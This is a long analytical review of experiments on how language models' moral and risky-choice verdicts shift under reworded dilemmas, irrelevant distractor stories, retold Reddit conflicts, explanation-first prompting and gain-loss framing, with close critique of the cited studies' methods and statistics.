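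- utilitarianism, deontology (following moral duties) or virtue ethics;
- egoism, altruism or loyalty to family;
- fairness and equality, obedience to the law, or safety first.

The 82% comes from the utilitarian framing and the 31% from the family framing. A model told to put family first should answer differently from one told to save the most lives, so these changes show that the models follow instructions. Only the default framing left the outlook to the model, and there was no second neutral framing to compare it with.

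The models included thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen, Gemini and Claude Sonnet. Thinking raised the rate of pulling the lever by seven percentage points in Qwen and Gemini, another change of verdict between modes. Ding and colleagues did not report whether the framings had more or less influence with thinking on. Even if they had, a smaller influence could have meant that the thinking models were worse at following instructions. They also collected only one answer for each combination of model, dilemma and framing, so the results don't show how much verdicts vary when the same prompt is repeated.

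Hosseini and colleagues came closer to a neutral change of wording when they renamed the option to decide randomly. Averaged over five models, four of them in both modes, that option drew 79.3% of choices as "decide randomly", 77.8% as "leave it to chance" and 73.5% as "flip a coin". It fell to 59.1% as "decline to choose", but refusing to decide is a different act from holding a lottery. Hosseini and colleagues give these averages for both modes together. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the option every time under all four wordings in both modes, which left nothing for thinking to improve. (Flash-Lite's "off" setting, like that of Gemini 3 Flash, still allowed minimal reasoning.)

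### An unpleasant story before the question

Moral psychologists have reported that smells and noise affect how willing people are to help others. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar effect in language models by putting a short, unrelated story before a moral question. In one unpleasant story, a foul-smelling drunk grabs your sleeve at a train station. Pleasant stories described scenes such as a quiet Saturday breakfast, and neutral ones described activities such as brushing one's hair. The questions included the MoralChoice scenarios that Zhou and colleagues had used, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave to each action.

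On the high-ambiguity scenarios, stories of every kind, including neutral ones, moved these probabilities by 10 to 21 points on average, depending on the model. The effect of the neutral stories suggests that the extra text mattered as well as its mood. On the clear-cut scenarios, most models' probabilities moved much less, but unpleasant stories tended to make the wrong action more likely.

Shaw and colleagues tested reasoning on only one small model, Qwen3-4B, and only on the clear-cut scenarios. They used two randomly chosen stories of each kind per scenario. The figures below are the average size of the shift in probability, in percentage points.

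| Story | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 1.66 | 1.17 |
| Neutral | 1.92 | 1.07 |
| Unpleasant | 5.01 | 5.25 |

Reasoning reduced the small shifts but not the large one. After an unpleasant story, the average probability of the right action fell from 98.3% to 95.4% with reasoning off, and from 99.5% to 94.6% with reasoning on. The drop was two points larger with reasoning on. That difference comes from a single small model and may not carry over to others, but there is no sign that reasoning removed the story's influence. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help either.

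The written reasoning suggests why the story still influenced the answers. In a case about a roommate, Qwen wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and used this to work out what the person would probably do. The prompt's wording may partly explain why Qwen made a prediction, since the story is told in the second person and followed by the question "Which of the following would you do?" A bad mood is reasonable evidence that someone will act wrongly, even though it does little to justify the act, so the same story might have less effect on a question about what the person should do.

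Larger models were often less sensitive on the clear-cut cases. Without reasoning, for example, unpleasant stories moved Qwen3-32B by 1.5 points. Shaw and colleagues did not test reasoning on the high-ambiguity scenarios, where it had the most room to help because stories moved Qwen3-4B by about 20 points.

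## Everyday conflicts retold and asked about in different ways

Most of these experiments use dilemmas of a few sentences, written by researchers. People who want advice usually tell a longer story in which they have a stake. To test models on such stories, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts date from January to March 2025 and are at least 1,000 characters long.

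GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each story without explicit reasoning. They could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or answer that more information was needed. The standard prompt called for a verdict followed by a one-paragraph explanation.

### Eleven versions of each story

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote every story in eleven ways. For each kind of rewrite, the table gives the share of verdicts that changed, averaged over the four models, and whether a careful judge could treat the change to the story as evidence.

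| Change to the story | Verdicts changed | Possible evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one background sentence | 7.9% | Rarely |
| Change one trivial detail | 6.9% | No |
| Add one irrelevant sentence | 8.1% | No |
| Keep the first person, remove Reddit terms | 21.3% | No |
| Retell in the third person | 27.3% | Perhaps, if a neutral account seems more reliable |
| Narrator expresses guilt | 10.5% | Weak |
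| Others blame the narrator | 11.6% | Yes |
| Narrator admits a pattern of such behavior | 12.1% | Yes |
| Narrator claims to have done nothing wrong | 11.0% | Weak |
| Others support the narrator | 9.1% | Yes |
| Other party has done this before | 10.6% | Yes |

The first three changes, the surface edits, altered 7.5% of verdicts on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that this is within the range of random variation. That is plausible for DeepSeek, which changed 8.2% of its verdicts after these edits and whose three answers to the same unedited story differed for 13.4% of stories. It is less plausible for GPT-4.1, which changed 7.3% of its verdicts but whose three answers differed for only 3.9% of stories.

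The right noise floor is even lower, because verdicts differ more often across three runs than across two. For GPT-4.1, repetition alone should change at most about 2.6% of verdicts, two thirds of the three-run rate.

The surface edits thus had a small but real effect on at least that model, though they didn't shift verdicts in any consistent direction. Some of the effect may come from flaws in the rewriting, such as a deletion that removed the narrator's height and weight from a discussion of body image.

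Longer irrelevant passages may have a larger effect. Shaw and colleagues added their unrelated stories to the prompts for 250 dilemmas from the same forum. The unpleasant stories shifted the probability of a given verdict by up to 28 percentage points on average, in directions that differed between models. However, three of the four models were small, and a shift in probability does not always change the verdict.

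### How much depends on who tells the story

The two point-of-view rewritings changed 24.3% of verdicts, ranging from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen. One rewriting kept the first person of the original posts, removed the references to Reddit and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?". It changed 21.3% of verdicts. The other retold the story in the third person and changed only six percentage points more, so the overall figure is weak evidence that a model's judgment depends heavily on who is speaking.

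Different answer labels may explain much of this. For the original posts, the models chose among the forum's abbreviations, such as "YTA" for "You're the Asshole". For the rewritten stories, according to the prompts in the paper's appendix, the options had different names, such as "At_Fault" or "Main_At_Fault". In the Moral Machine experiments, changing only the labels changed many choices.

The forum's vocabulary may also lead a model to judge as the forum does, usually by siding with one party. Without that vocabulary, the models more often blamed both parties or neither. A cleaner test of point of view would compare the first-person and third-person versions using the same labels.

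*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to 200 original posts with their answers to third-person versions about "Person A". The forum's top comment had judged each poster to be in the wrong. A pair scored 1 if the model was more lenient when the person asked directly, 0 if it was harsher, and ½ if its judgment was the same. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they did not favor the person asking.

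This average is good news about flattery, but it doesn't show that individual verdicts stayed the same. A model that was more lenient on 20% of the posts and harsher on another 20% would also average 0.50. Isley and colleagues did not vary reasoning either. They found that a request about tone could affect the judgment. Telling Claude to respond more receptively raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56, but the score was 0.48 when Claude first gave its judgment and then revised only the tone.

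A smaller comparison in *What Did They Mean?* (2026) suggests that the narrator does have an advantage. Models adopted the narrator's account in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, but with so few prompts, the gap could easily be due to chance.

### What a careful judge might respond to

In one of the Reddit stories, the narrator's girlfriend often has severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asked for a cup of Earl Grey, the narrator asked whether she was sure and tried to change her mind, which upset her. Three of the four models blamed no one in the original version. One rewrite replaced the closing question, "Am I the asshole for questioning her decision??", with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Those three models then blamed the narrator, whom Claude called "paternalistic".

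The new ending didn't change what the narrator had done to the girlfriend. The models were judging the attempt to talk her out of the tea, and the narrator's later confidence is very weak evidence about that, although a reader might find the new ending less humble and trust the rest of the account less. The experimenters had added the sentence to win the narrator support, but it had the opposite effect. Across all the stories, such claims of innocence raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

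Other additions deserve more weight. If the narrator admits to having reacted this way before, an outburst looks less like a lapse under pressure. If most of the narrator's friends think the reaction was excessive, they may know something the story leaves out. Adding the friends' criticism raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, which is the reasonable direction.

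A low flip rate for changes like these may mean that the models gave real evidence too little weight. The six additions changed 10.8% of verdicts, only about three points more than the trivial edits did. Adding that the other party had "done this kind of thing before" changed 10.6%, compared with 8.1% for an irrelevant sentence about something like the weather. However, more than half of the original verdicts already blamed the other party, and further evidence against that party could not flip those.

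### An explanation before the verdict

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how they asked for the verdict, using a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten stories. In one condition, the model had to write its explanation before its verdict. In another, the instructions for judging moved from the user's message to the *system message*, which developers use for standing instructions. In the last, the model received only the story, with no instructions or answer options.

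The explanation-first condition directly tests written reasoning, because the explanation that used to follow the verdict now comes first and can influence it. Putting the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts on the 100 unaltered stories in the sample, with 13% changing for Claude, 21% for GPT-4.1, 27% for DeepSeek and 30% for Qwen. On the same stories, the share of verdicts blaming both parties or neither rose from 15.2% to 20.5%. Reviewing what each person did before giving a verdict may make it harder to put all the blame on one of them.

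Asking for reasons is therefore another way of changing the presentation, and it can change the verdict. If a model gives one answer to a quick question and another when asked to think it through, we can't assume that only the second reflects its real view.

The 22.8% should not all be credited to reasoning, though, because moving the instructions to the system message changed 22.5% of verdicts without adding any reasoning. The share of verdicts that blamed only one party fell from 71.0% to 67.2% when the explanation came first, but rose to 78.8% when the instructions were in the system message.

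Noise also accounts for part of both figures, probably more than the 8.3% floor from the full collection, because the sample has a smaller share of the most stable verdicts, those that blame the other party. The researchers chose equal numbers of stories on which GPT-4.1 had blamed the narrator, the other party, both and neither. Verdicts that blame the other party therefore made up only a quarter of GPT-4.1's verdicts in the sample, compared with 55.6% of the original verdicts in the full collection. Verdicts that blame both or neither, which are the most fragile, made up half of the sample. The paper reports no separate noise floor for this sample.

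However, these changes mostly favored the narrator, which noise alone would not explain. In the explanation-first and system-message conditions together, 940 changes were from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 295 were the reverse.

With only the story in the prompt, 55% of verdicts changed, and the share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. This comparison is less reliable because another model had to classify the free-form replies. On a set of test replies, it agreed with one human reviewer only 47.5% of the time and with another only 55.9%, and it recorded "no verdict" far more often than they did. Huang's transcribers had the easier task of recording only which of two actions a reply supported.

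Reasoning before the decision also changed models' choices in self-driving-car dilemmas. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, asked a range of models to choose which group to save and to give their reasons either before or after choosing. The models averaged 0.641 when they chose first and 0.792 when they gave reasons first, on a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger). Reasons given before the choice were also more closely related to it than reasons given afterward, as one would expect if they influenced the decision.

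Neither experiment shows whether reasoning makes verdicts steadier when the story changes. Testing that would require measuring how often rewriting a story flips the verdict when the model gives its verdict first and when it explains first, then comparing the two rates. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva instead report how often the two orders disagree on the same text.

There is some evidence outside morality that explanations make models' verdicts more consistent. In an experiment in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), models compared the quality of answers. Most of the judgments became less consistent when models gave no explanation before the verdict, especially for weaker models. On the harder comparisons, some of the strongest models were at least as consistent without one.

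### Reasoning models and the same stories

As an exploratory check, van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the 1,200 stories to four reasoning models. They report that 19.4% of the verdicts flipped overall, with rates of 22.9% for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, 18.7% for DeepSeek R1, 18.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and 17.2% for o3-mini. They compare the overall rate with the 12.4% of verdicts that changed across all the rewritings in the main study, and conclude that reasoning did not make verdicts more stable.

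That comparison is unsound because the 12.4% comes from the full collection, where stable verdicts were common, and the 19.4% comes from a sample chosen to contain many fragile ones. Non-reasoning models would probably also have flipped more often on that sample.

It is also unclear what the 19.4% measures. With one comparison per story for each of the four models, that rate would give about 930 flips, but an appendix table lists 168 for all the reasoning models. The figure also does not match the rate at which verdicts differed between any two ways of asking. R1 was the least stable by that measure, at 27.0%, followed by QwQ at 25.1%, Claude at 21.2% and o3-mini at 14.9%.

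The appendix has a better comparison, which gives the share of stories on which each model reached the same verdict in the verdict-first, explanation-first and system-message conditions, and the result for a non-reasoning model from the same developer.

| Without reasoning | Same verdict in all three conditions | With reasoning | Same verdict in all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 69.2% |
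| DeepSeek V3 | 58.6% | DeepSeek R1 | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.6% | QwQ-32B | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | o3-mini | 78.4% |

The Claude comparison is the clearest test of thinking because only that setting changed. Thinking raised agreement by 1.4 points. DeepSeek built R1 by training the base model of V3 to reason, so R1's 2.7-point gain over V3 includes any other effects of that training. With roughly 1,100 stories per model, chance alone could explain either gain, but a true gain of more than about five points for Claude or seven for DeepSeek is unlikely.

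O3-mini's 19.5-point advantage is far too large to be due to chance, but o3-mini and GPT-4.1 differ in more than reasoning. The sample also put GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage, because the researchers selected the stories by GPT-4.1's own verdicts, and in half of them it had given a fragile type of verdict. This may be why GPT-4.1 scored so low here even though it was the most consistent of the four original models when the same prompt was repeated.

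A lack of reasoning can't explain Claude's small gain, since its traces (the written reasoning before the answer) averaged 638 words, compared with 420 for R1. Reversing the order of the verdict and explanation should also affect a model less if it thinks first, because it has already reasoned before giving either. Yet Claude with thinking still gave different verdicts on almost a third of the stories.

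The traces suggest one explanation. The model that classified them judged that in 58.3% of them, the reasoning model took a side in the first third of its analysis, before weighing both people's conduct. Much of the remaining text may then have supported a conclusion that the prompt's wording had already influenced.

Reasoning may help more than these results show, because the researchers did not repeat identical prompts with the reasoning models. Reasoning could have weakened the prompt's influence while adding random variation that hid the improvement. It may also help less, because R1 failed to give a usable answer to 9.5% of the explanation-first prompts. If those stories were harder than average, leaving them out made R1 look more stable than it was.

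These comparisons all test changes in how the question is asked. The paper gives no matched results on whether thinking makes a verdict less likely to change when the conflict is retold in the third person or the narrator claims innocence.

### When a model checks its own reasoning

Reasoning models often re-check their judgments, for example by considering whether they are too harsh or how the quarrel looks from the other person's side. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for such re-checking in 9,831 traces from Claude, R1 and QwQ. Verdicts were less consistent when models re-checked their reasoning. When a model did so in all three conditions, it gave the same verdict in all of them 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never re-checked.

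A difficult story could cause both the re-checking and the unstable verdict, since there is more to reconsider when each side has a good case. The link between them therefore doesn't show that re-checking does harm. Verdicts flip most under rewriting on the stories where a model's answers also vary when the same prompt is repeated.

An invented example shows how large a gap difficulty alone can produce. A model judges 50 hard stories and 50 easy ones. Its verdicts agree on 35% of the hard stories and 80% of the easy ones, whether or not it re-checks them. If it re-checks 45 of the hard stories and 10 of the easy ones, agreement is 43% on the stories it re-checked and 75% on the others.

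Some evidence suggests that the stories themselves prompt the re-checking. When one model re-checked its reasoning about a story, the others did so 85.2% of the time, compared with 45.8% of traces overall. But the appendix reports re-checking in 85.6% of traces, and if that were the right base rate, 85.2% would not indicate a shared pattern. The 45.8% rate fits the other results better. If the models had re-checked 85.6% of the time, too many stories would fall into the group with 37.9% agreement for overall agreement to reach the 61% to 69% these three models achieved.

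Research on other kinds of problems gives mixed support to the idea that models re-check their work more when a problem is harder. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that several families of reasoning models use words such as "wait" more often as problems become more complex. In mathematics, though, *First Try Matters* (2025) finds more re-checking after a first answer on easier problems than on harder ones. The results may differ partly because the two papers count different things, since a model can hesitate many times before it reaches any answer.

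Re-checking also seems to change few answers. In *First Try Matters*, more than 90% of re-checks left the first answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that 85–95% of re-checks only confirmed earlier steps. If moral re-checks change answers as rarely, they are unlikely to cut agreement by half. But they may change answers more often, because a mathematical step can be checked against a rule, while a model reconsidering a quarrel can always find something else to weigh.

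The classifier judged that half of Claude's traces contained a serious reconsideration that could have changed the verdict, compared with 21.5% of R1's and 14.0% of QwQ's. QwQ often wrote "but wait" and went through the alternatives again without settling on a consistent view. Claude was also the most stable of the three across the ways of asking, but QwQ was slightly more stable than R1 despite having fewer serious reconsiderations. Three models are too few to show that serious reconsideration makes verdicts more stable.

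A better test would hold difficulty constant by giving a model the same story many times and comparing the runs with and without re-checking. If re-checking caused the instability, verdicts would vary more in the runs that included it.

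## Gains and losses: the same outcomes described two ways

A rewritten Reddit story may differ slightly in meaning from the original, but it is easier to check that two versions of a problem match when the outcomes are given as numbers. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, Program A saves 200 people, while Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people die under Program A, while under Program B there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die.

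Both versions describe the same programs, because if 200 of the 600 people survive, the other 400 die. Both programs save 200 people on average. Someone could reasonably prefer either the certainty or the gamble, but a change in wording from lives saved to lives lost is no reason to switch. Psychologists call this kind of rewording *gain-loss framing*.

Many people do switch. The survey dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025) includes a replication in which people answered on a scale from 1 (strongly favor Program A) to 6 (strongly favor Program B). The average was 2.85 with the gain wording and 3.84 with the loss wording, on opposite sides of the 3.5 midpoint.

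Even "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" may not be equivalent. People may read the first as at least 200, which leaves some hope for the rest, and the second as at least 400. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites work by Mandel showing that the framing effect largely disappears once researchers account for how people read the numbers. A careful test would avoid this ambiguity by saying "exactly 200".

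### Answers without reasoning

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) measured the effect in models that answer at once. They wrote four problems of this kind, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and worded each one both as gains and as losses. They told six models to reply with only "A" or "B", and switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking so that it would also answer at once.

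All six models chose the safe option more often under the gain wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the safe option 84% of the time under the gain wording and 5% of the time under the loss wording.

Chandramouli and Gernand then let the models read more before choosing. Seven information cards covered topics such as cost, timing, benefits and the worst case, and a model could open up to two, three or four of them. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

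| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Two cards shrank the gap in every model, but this doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to the wording. Most of the added details counted against the gamble. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time under the gain wording, so making the gamble look worse would raise the rate of safe choices only under the loss wording, which would narrow the gap. In Huang's formula, the cards may have moved the models' preference away from a tie without reducing the effect of the wording. The prompt also changed from one step to two when cards became available, which may explain part of the drop.

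The cards could also have helped by showing the model both descriptions. The benefits card states what each option saves, and the worst-case card states what it may lose. But at the four-card limit, GPT-4o-mini opened both cards in at least 81% of its runs and its gap was as large as with no cards, so reading both descriptions evidently did not help that model.

In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the remaining gap came from the one problem about human lives. With cards available, they chose the safe option at least 96% of the time in every other scenario, but only 73% and 66% of the time when the outcome was worded as 400 people dying. A flaw in the problem may explain part of this. Its introduction describes an outbreak expected to "affect" 600 people, so a model given the gain version is never told that those who are not saved will die.

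The size of the effect also depended on the exact wording. With no cards, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points across the original and two paraphrases, depending on the model.

### Gambles for money

Chandramouli and Gernand did not test reasoning models because an earlier experiment had found them largely insensitive to gain-loss framing. In that experiment, reported in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), 20 models and 360 people chose between gambles for money. One pair offered an 80% chance of 5,000 or 3,500 for certain. The researchers varied the order of the options, swapped gains for losses, and presented the odds either directly or as a list of past payoffs. Combined with three kinds of instruction about explanations, these variations made 324 questions, and each model answered each question ten times.

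The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much like someone who always takes the option with the higher expected payoff (each payoff multiplied by its probability), with correlations of 0.86 to 1. The order of the options hardly affected their choices. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations below 0.5, and the order strongly affected their choices.

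The result on order is good evidence of invariance, because nothing else in the question changed. The result on framing is harder to use. Ge and colleagues report that the reasoning models were insensitive to it and the conversational models highly sensitive, but their loss version does not redescribe the same outcomes. It replaces "5,000 with probability 0.80" by "lose 5,000 with probability 0.80", so the chooser now faces a loss where there had been a win. Their score reflects this:

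frame consistency = 1 − (1/|X|) Σ |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p is the share of answers that pick a given option, such as the gamble, and the sum runs over the set X of questions. To get the top score of 1, a model that takes the gamble for gains must refuse it for losses. That is right for someone who maximizes expected payoff, because the gamble wins or loses 4,000 on average, compared with 3,500 for the other option. But a consistent person makes the same choice in both versions of the 600-lives problem, so a score for that problem would have to be 1 − |p(gain) − p(loss)|.

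The difference matters, as three imaginary choosers facing the 5,000 and 3,500 pair show.

| Chooser | Takes the gamble for gains | Takes the gamble for losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected payoff | Always | Never | 1 |
| Always takes the certain option | Never | Never | 0 |
| Plays safe with gains, gambles with losses | Never | Always | 1 |

The last chooser behaves as people typically do in the 600-lives problem and still gets a perfect score, while the consistently cautious one gets zero. This may be why Ge and colleagues found, to their surprise, that people seemed much less affected by framing than the conversational models did. The reasoning models' high scores show that these models correctly reversed their choices when wins became losses, but not how they would respond to the same outcomes described in two ways.

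It is also unclear how much some of the models reasoned. Ge and colleagues report a temperature of 1 and a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, but they do not report thinking settings. Both GPT-5.1, which they class as a reasoning model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they class as conversational, can run with thinking on or off.

### Mathematical training and requests for an explanation

Open models allow a closer comparison, because developers often release a conversational and a reasoning version of the same model. Ge and colleagues fitted a formula to each version's choices. The chance of choosing option A over option B is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is A's value minus B's and β measures decisiveness, much as 1/s does in Huang's formula. When β is near zero, the model chooses almost at random. The fit allowed β to range from 0.01 to 1,000. The table gives the results for gambles with stated odds.

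| Model | Conversational version, gains / losses | Reasoning version, gains / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 / 0.01 | 1,000 / 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56 / 0.01 | 726 / 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

The reasoning versions were far more decisive than the conversational ones, especially about losses, where two of the conversational versions chose at random according to the fit. A model that always picked the first option printed would also look random in this fit, because the formula doesn't include option order.

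Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups. But training and written reasoning changed together in these pairs, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Olmo's history raises some doubt that training is the sole explanation. Its developers started the conversational 7B version from a partly trained copy of the reasoning version. That copy was already highly decisive, but the conversational version was much less so. Either the later training undid the effect of the earlier training, or the model benefits from the earlier training only when it writes out its reasoning.

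Asking for an explanation had a smaller and less regular effect. The prompts asked for "A" or "B" alone, the letter plus one sentence, or the letter plus a brief mathematical explanation. Most conversational models came closer to maximizing expected payoff when asked for one sentence. They often did worse with a mathematical explanation than with one sentence, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with either kind of explanation than with the letter alone. Four of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1, barely changed, but two open ones shifted noticeably when asked for a mathematical explanation.

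This was not a clean test of chain-of-thought prompting. The instruction mentioned the choice before the explanation, and Ge and colleagues did not separate answers that gave the explanation first from those that gave the choice first.

### The same odds in requests for advice

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the same odds as either a gain or a loss. The researchers wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal disputes. In one, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that there will not be one. Seven models recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain" at four levels of probability.

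The recommendation changed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases. Of these changes, 98% were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.6% of all cases were reversals between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. This change and the change from "yes" to "uncertain" made up 92% of all changes, so when the recommendation changed, it was nearly always less favorable under the loss wording.

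Random variation explains only a small part of this. Zhang and colleagues repeated each question three times, using three of the models and more conversational prompts. Answers differed in 7.1% of comparisons between identical prompts and in 34.3% of comparisons between the gain and loss versions.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Reversed between "yes" and "no" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
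| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally reason before they answer, yet they did no better than GPT-4.1-mini, which does not. This counts against the idea that reasoning models are generally immune to framing. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning itself, because Zhang and colleagues report no reasoning settings or token counts. They set the temperature to 0 and capped most models at 1,500 tokens per answer, but allowed Qwen 8,192 because it wrote out a longer visible chain of reasoning. Qwen changed its answers least often, though only slightly less often than Claude.

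Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation more often than Claude in the main test but less often in the conversational prompts. In those prompts, which covered 32 of the scenarios, Gemini changed its recommendation in 14.1% of cases and Claude in 32.0%.

Some of the sensitivity may also be reasonable. A user who mentions the 40% chance of failure may be more worried than one who mentions the 60% chance of success, and an adviser could take that into account. Ge and colleagues' gambles contain no such hint, because nobody in them is asking for advice.

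### Stating the odds in a standard form

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on the same 32 scenarios. One replaced the user's phrase with a standard sentence that gives both probabilities, a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome. The share of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%.

That drop was nearly guaranteed because the gain and loss versions both turn into the same standard sentence, so the model gets the same prompt twice. The remaining 6.7% is about what repetition alone produces. A company could therefore make its chatbot's advice more consistent by rewriting the odds before they reach the model, but the result isn't evidence that the model became any less sensitive to wording. The standard sentence also puts the favorable outcome first, and a different wording might lead to different advice.

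The other remedy left the user's phrase in place and told the model to identify both probabilities before giving advice. This only reduced the changes to 22.8%. Of everything the experiment tried, this instruction was closest to chain-of-thought prompting, but the required answer format put the recommendation first and the explanation last. A model without a thinking mode therefore couldn't write out the probabilities before making its recommendation.

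### The missing test with lives

No published experiment seems to have tested the same model with reasoning on and off on the 600-lives problem, or on any other choice described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. Studies that compared the two settings on moral scenarios, such as Madur's, did not vary gain-loss wording. Whether reasoning changes how models respond to "save" versus "kill" is also untested. Chandramouli and Gernand have released their prompts, so a simple first step would be to repeat their experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on.

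The one result for a reasoning model on the outbreak problem comes from *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), which tested gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, but had no comparison with reasoning turned off. When the prompt presented the problem as a routine task, the model nearly always chose the sure option, and the gap between the wordings was 2 points. When the prompt said it was a framing study, the gap rose to 62 points, more than the roughly 50 points typical of people. The model may have been reproducing the result that such studies are known for. Chandramouli and Gernand told their models that they were participants in "a decision-making study", without mentioning framing, and this could also have widened the gaps they found.

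A gap of 2 points is weak evidence of robustness if the model nearly always makes the same choice. In another of Bose's conditions, an instruction to be skeptical and independent-minded reduced how often the model chose the sure option to about 50% under both wordings. This is a better test, because an effect of wording should be easiest to see near 50%. The gap was still only 4 points on the outbreak problem, but on an invented logistics problem it was 14 points, in the opposite direction from the gap usually seen in people.

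Framing can also shift a model's probabilities without changing its choices. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a case study of a decision model called Jev, all 1,000 answers to an edited framing task favored the certain option. Yet the loss wording lowered Jev's average probability for the risky option by about 11 points.

Two other experiments switched thinking on and off, but neither used choices about lives saved and lost. Payne gave Claude Sonnet 4 seven stories about business, careers, sport and international crises, each with a safe, a moderate and a risky option, scored 0, 1 and 2. Payne then compared the average scores for the gain and loss versions. In six of the seven stories, thinking changed the difference between the two averages by 0.12 or less. In the business story, thinking changed it by 0.32. The model chose slightly riskier options in the loss version than in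 the gain version without thinking, and safer ones with thinking.

However, Payne's paired stories contain different facts. In the sports story, with two minutes left to play, the team is tied in the gain version and 15 points behind in the loss version. A coach who is behind has good reason to take more risks. The models probably also reasoned in the "off" setting, since they were told to give a rationale along with the decision. In a printed example, GPT-4o, which has no thinking mode, weighs all three options before it decides.

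*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested models for six biases and recorded how much they reasoned. Its five framing questions were all about managers' decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote no reasoning tokens with thinking off and an average of 437 to 620 with it on, while GPT-5.1 went from none to about 117. Framing moved answers by about a third of the answer scale, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce this. Across all six biases, the average effect in GPT-5.1 was 0.24 of the scale without thinking and 0.30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

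All seven models that Kraishan tested showed the reverse of the human framing effect. Kraishan suggests that training may have overcorrected a human bias. But the test used only five questions, so the reversal may instead reflect those questions or the way the benchmark scores them. Kraishan also notes an earlier assessment by Knipper and colleagues, in which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 were less affected by framing than other models but showed no similar advantage on other biases.

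### From gambles to moral dilemmas

The best reason to expect reasoning to help comes from Ge and colleagues' gambles, where a model that reasons can calculate which option has the higher expected payoff, regardless of the order of the options. The same calculation can't settle the 600-lives problem, because both programs save an expected 200 lives. A model that relied on it would find the programs tied, which is when wording has the most influence according to Huang's formula.

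In Payne's military stories, the options had equal expected values, and o3 calculated these correctly about 85% of the time. In a printed example from a loss version, o3 wrote that the options were equal but that negotiating "concedes half the area permanently", and it chose a military response. In another, apparently from a gain version, it did the same calculation, called negotiating a "guaranteed territorial gain", and chose to negotiate. In both examples, the rest of the reasoning repeated the story's framing.

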